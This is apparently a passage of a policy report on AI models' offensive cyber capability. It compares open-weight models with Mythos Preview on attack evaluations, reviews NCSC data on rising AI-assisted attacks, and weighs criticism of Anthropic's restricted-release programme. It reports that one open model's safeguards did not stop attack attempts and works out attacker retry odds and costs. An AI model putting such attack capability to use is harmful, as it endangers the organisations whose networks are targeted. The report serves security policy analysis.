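| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a practice company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
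| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 flaws in V8 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer of those models would have got less help.

Kimi K3 was therefore far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, which was Mythos Preview's most worrying skill. It was closer at attacking a weakly defended network. An attacker with a one-in-ten success rate can also keep trying, and if attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). AISI put the cost of one such run with GLM-5.2 at about $46. However, the practice network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the alarms from nine failed attempts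 might well alert someone.

If the four-to-seven-month lag AISI reports applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up between August and November. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos was an unusually large jump. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

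On either estimate, defenders' head start is short compared with the time repairs take, and they have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. In early November, 88% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Partners fixing their own products may have done much better, as Mozilla did.

### Whether attacks fell

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software built for penetration testers, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to attack the European Commission in October.

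The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited. AI let them search faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes. The agency judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

The rise in attacks doesn't prove that vetted access failed, since there might have been even more without it. The attacks used no new weaknesses, but that doesn't prove vetted access worked. Restricting Mythos may have kept attackers from finding new flaws, or they may not have needed any. Woodward and Rogoyski noted that earlier AI-assisted attacks also relied on familiar weaknesses.

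In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that, according to the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked attackers often exploited flaws that had long had a patch. Glasswing was never likely to stop such attacks, and for many organisations, installing existing patches would help more than finding new flaws.

The same review contains the best outside evidence that defenders are fixing more flaws. Major technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair. But he didn't credit vetted access in particular, and some of the AI was probably public or the companies' own. For example, SecurityWeek couldn't tell whether Mythos or Google's own tools had caused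 a surge in the number of flaws found in Chrome.

When the review came out on 3 November, officials said experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in known flaws. Three weeks later, the agency dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. Both statements can be true, because attacks through old passwords and exposed services can increase without attackers exploiting newly found flaws.

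The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, since they own their systems and can change them. But its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### Large firms and marketing

Critics also question who benefits from restricted release. The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that so few had led to patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected in particular to Anthropic's refusal to release details, which amounted to "trust us". VulnCheck suspected an "overhyped marketing campaign". Woodward and Rogoyski also see AI companies' warnings about their own models as partly publicity from firms that need enormous investment.

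Anthropic's main answer is that it can't safely describe unpatched flaws, and that it publishes more once the disclosure period ends. Its ledger partly addresses Schneier's objection, because each entry contains a hash that outsiders can check later, but the ledger covers only open-source findings. Outsiders must still trust Anthropic and its partners for the headline figure of 10,000 flaws in partners' software.

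The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worries that AI companies could treat open-source projects as a testing ground and use the flaws they find to win business contracts. It approves of having outside firms check reports first, but wants AI companies to do much more to support maintainers. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because impressive discoveries in open-source software advertise a scanning tool it sells to businesses. The flaws are still real, and a project like wolfSSL benefits from a good report whatever the sender's motive.

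The results so far support the complaint that restricted release favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners could search their own products first and had engineers to fix the flaws, while volunteers mostly received other people's findings. Anthropic replies that fixes to widely used software protect everyone who depends on it. Wider access and subsidies have since made it easier for small teams to find flaws, but a team that already has more reports than it can handle needs people to check the reports and fix the flaws.
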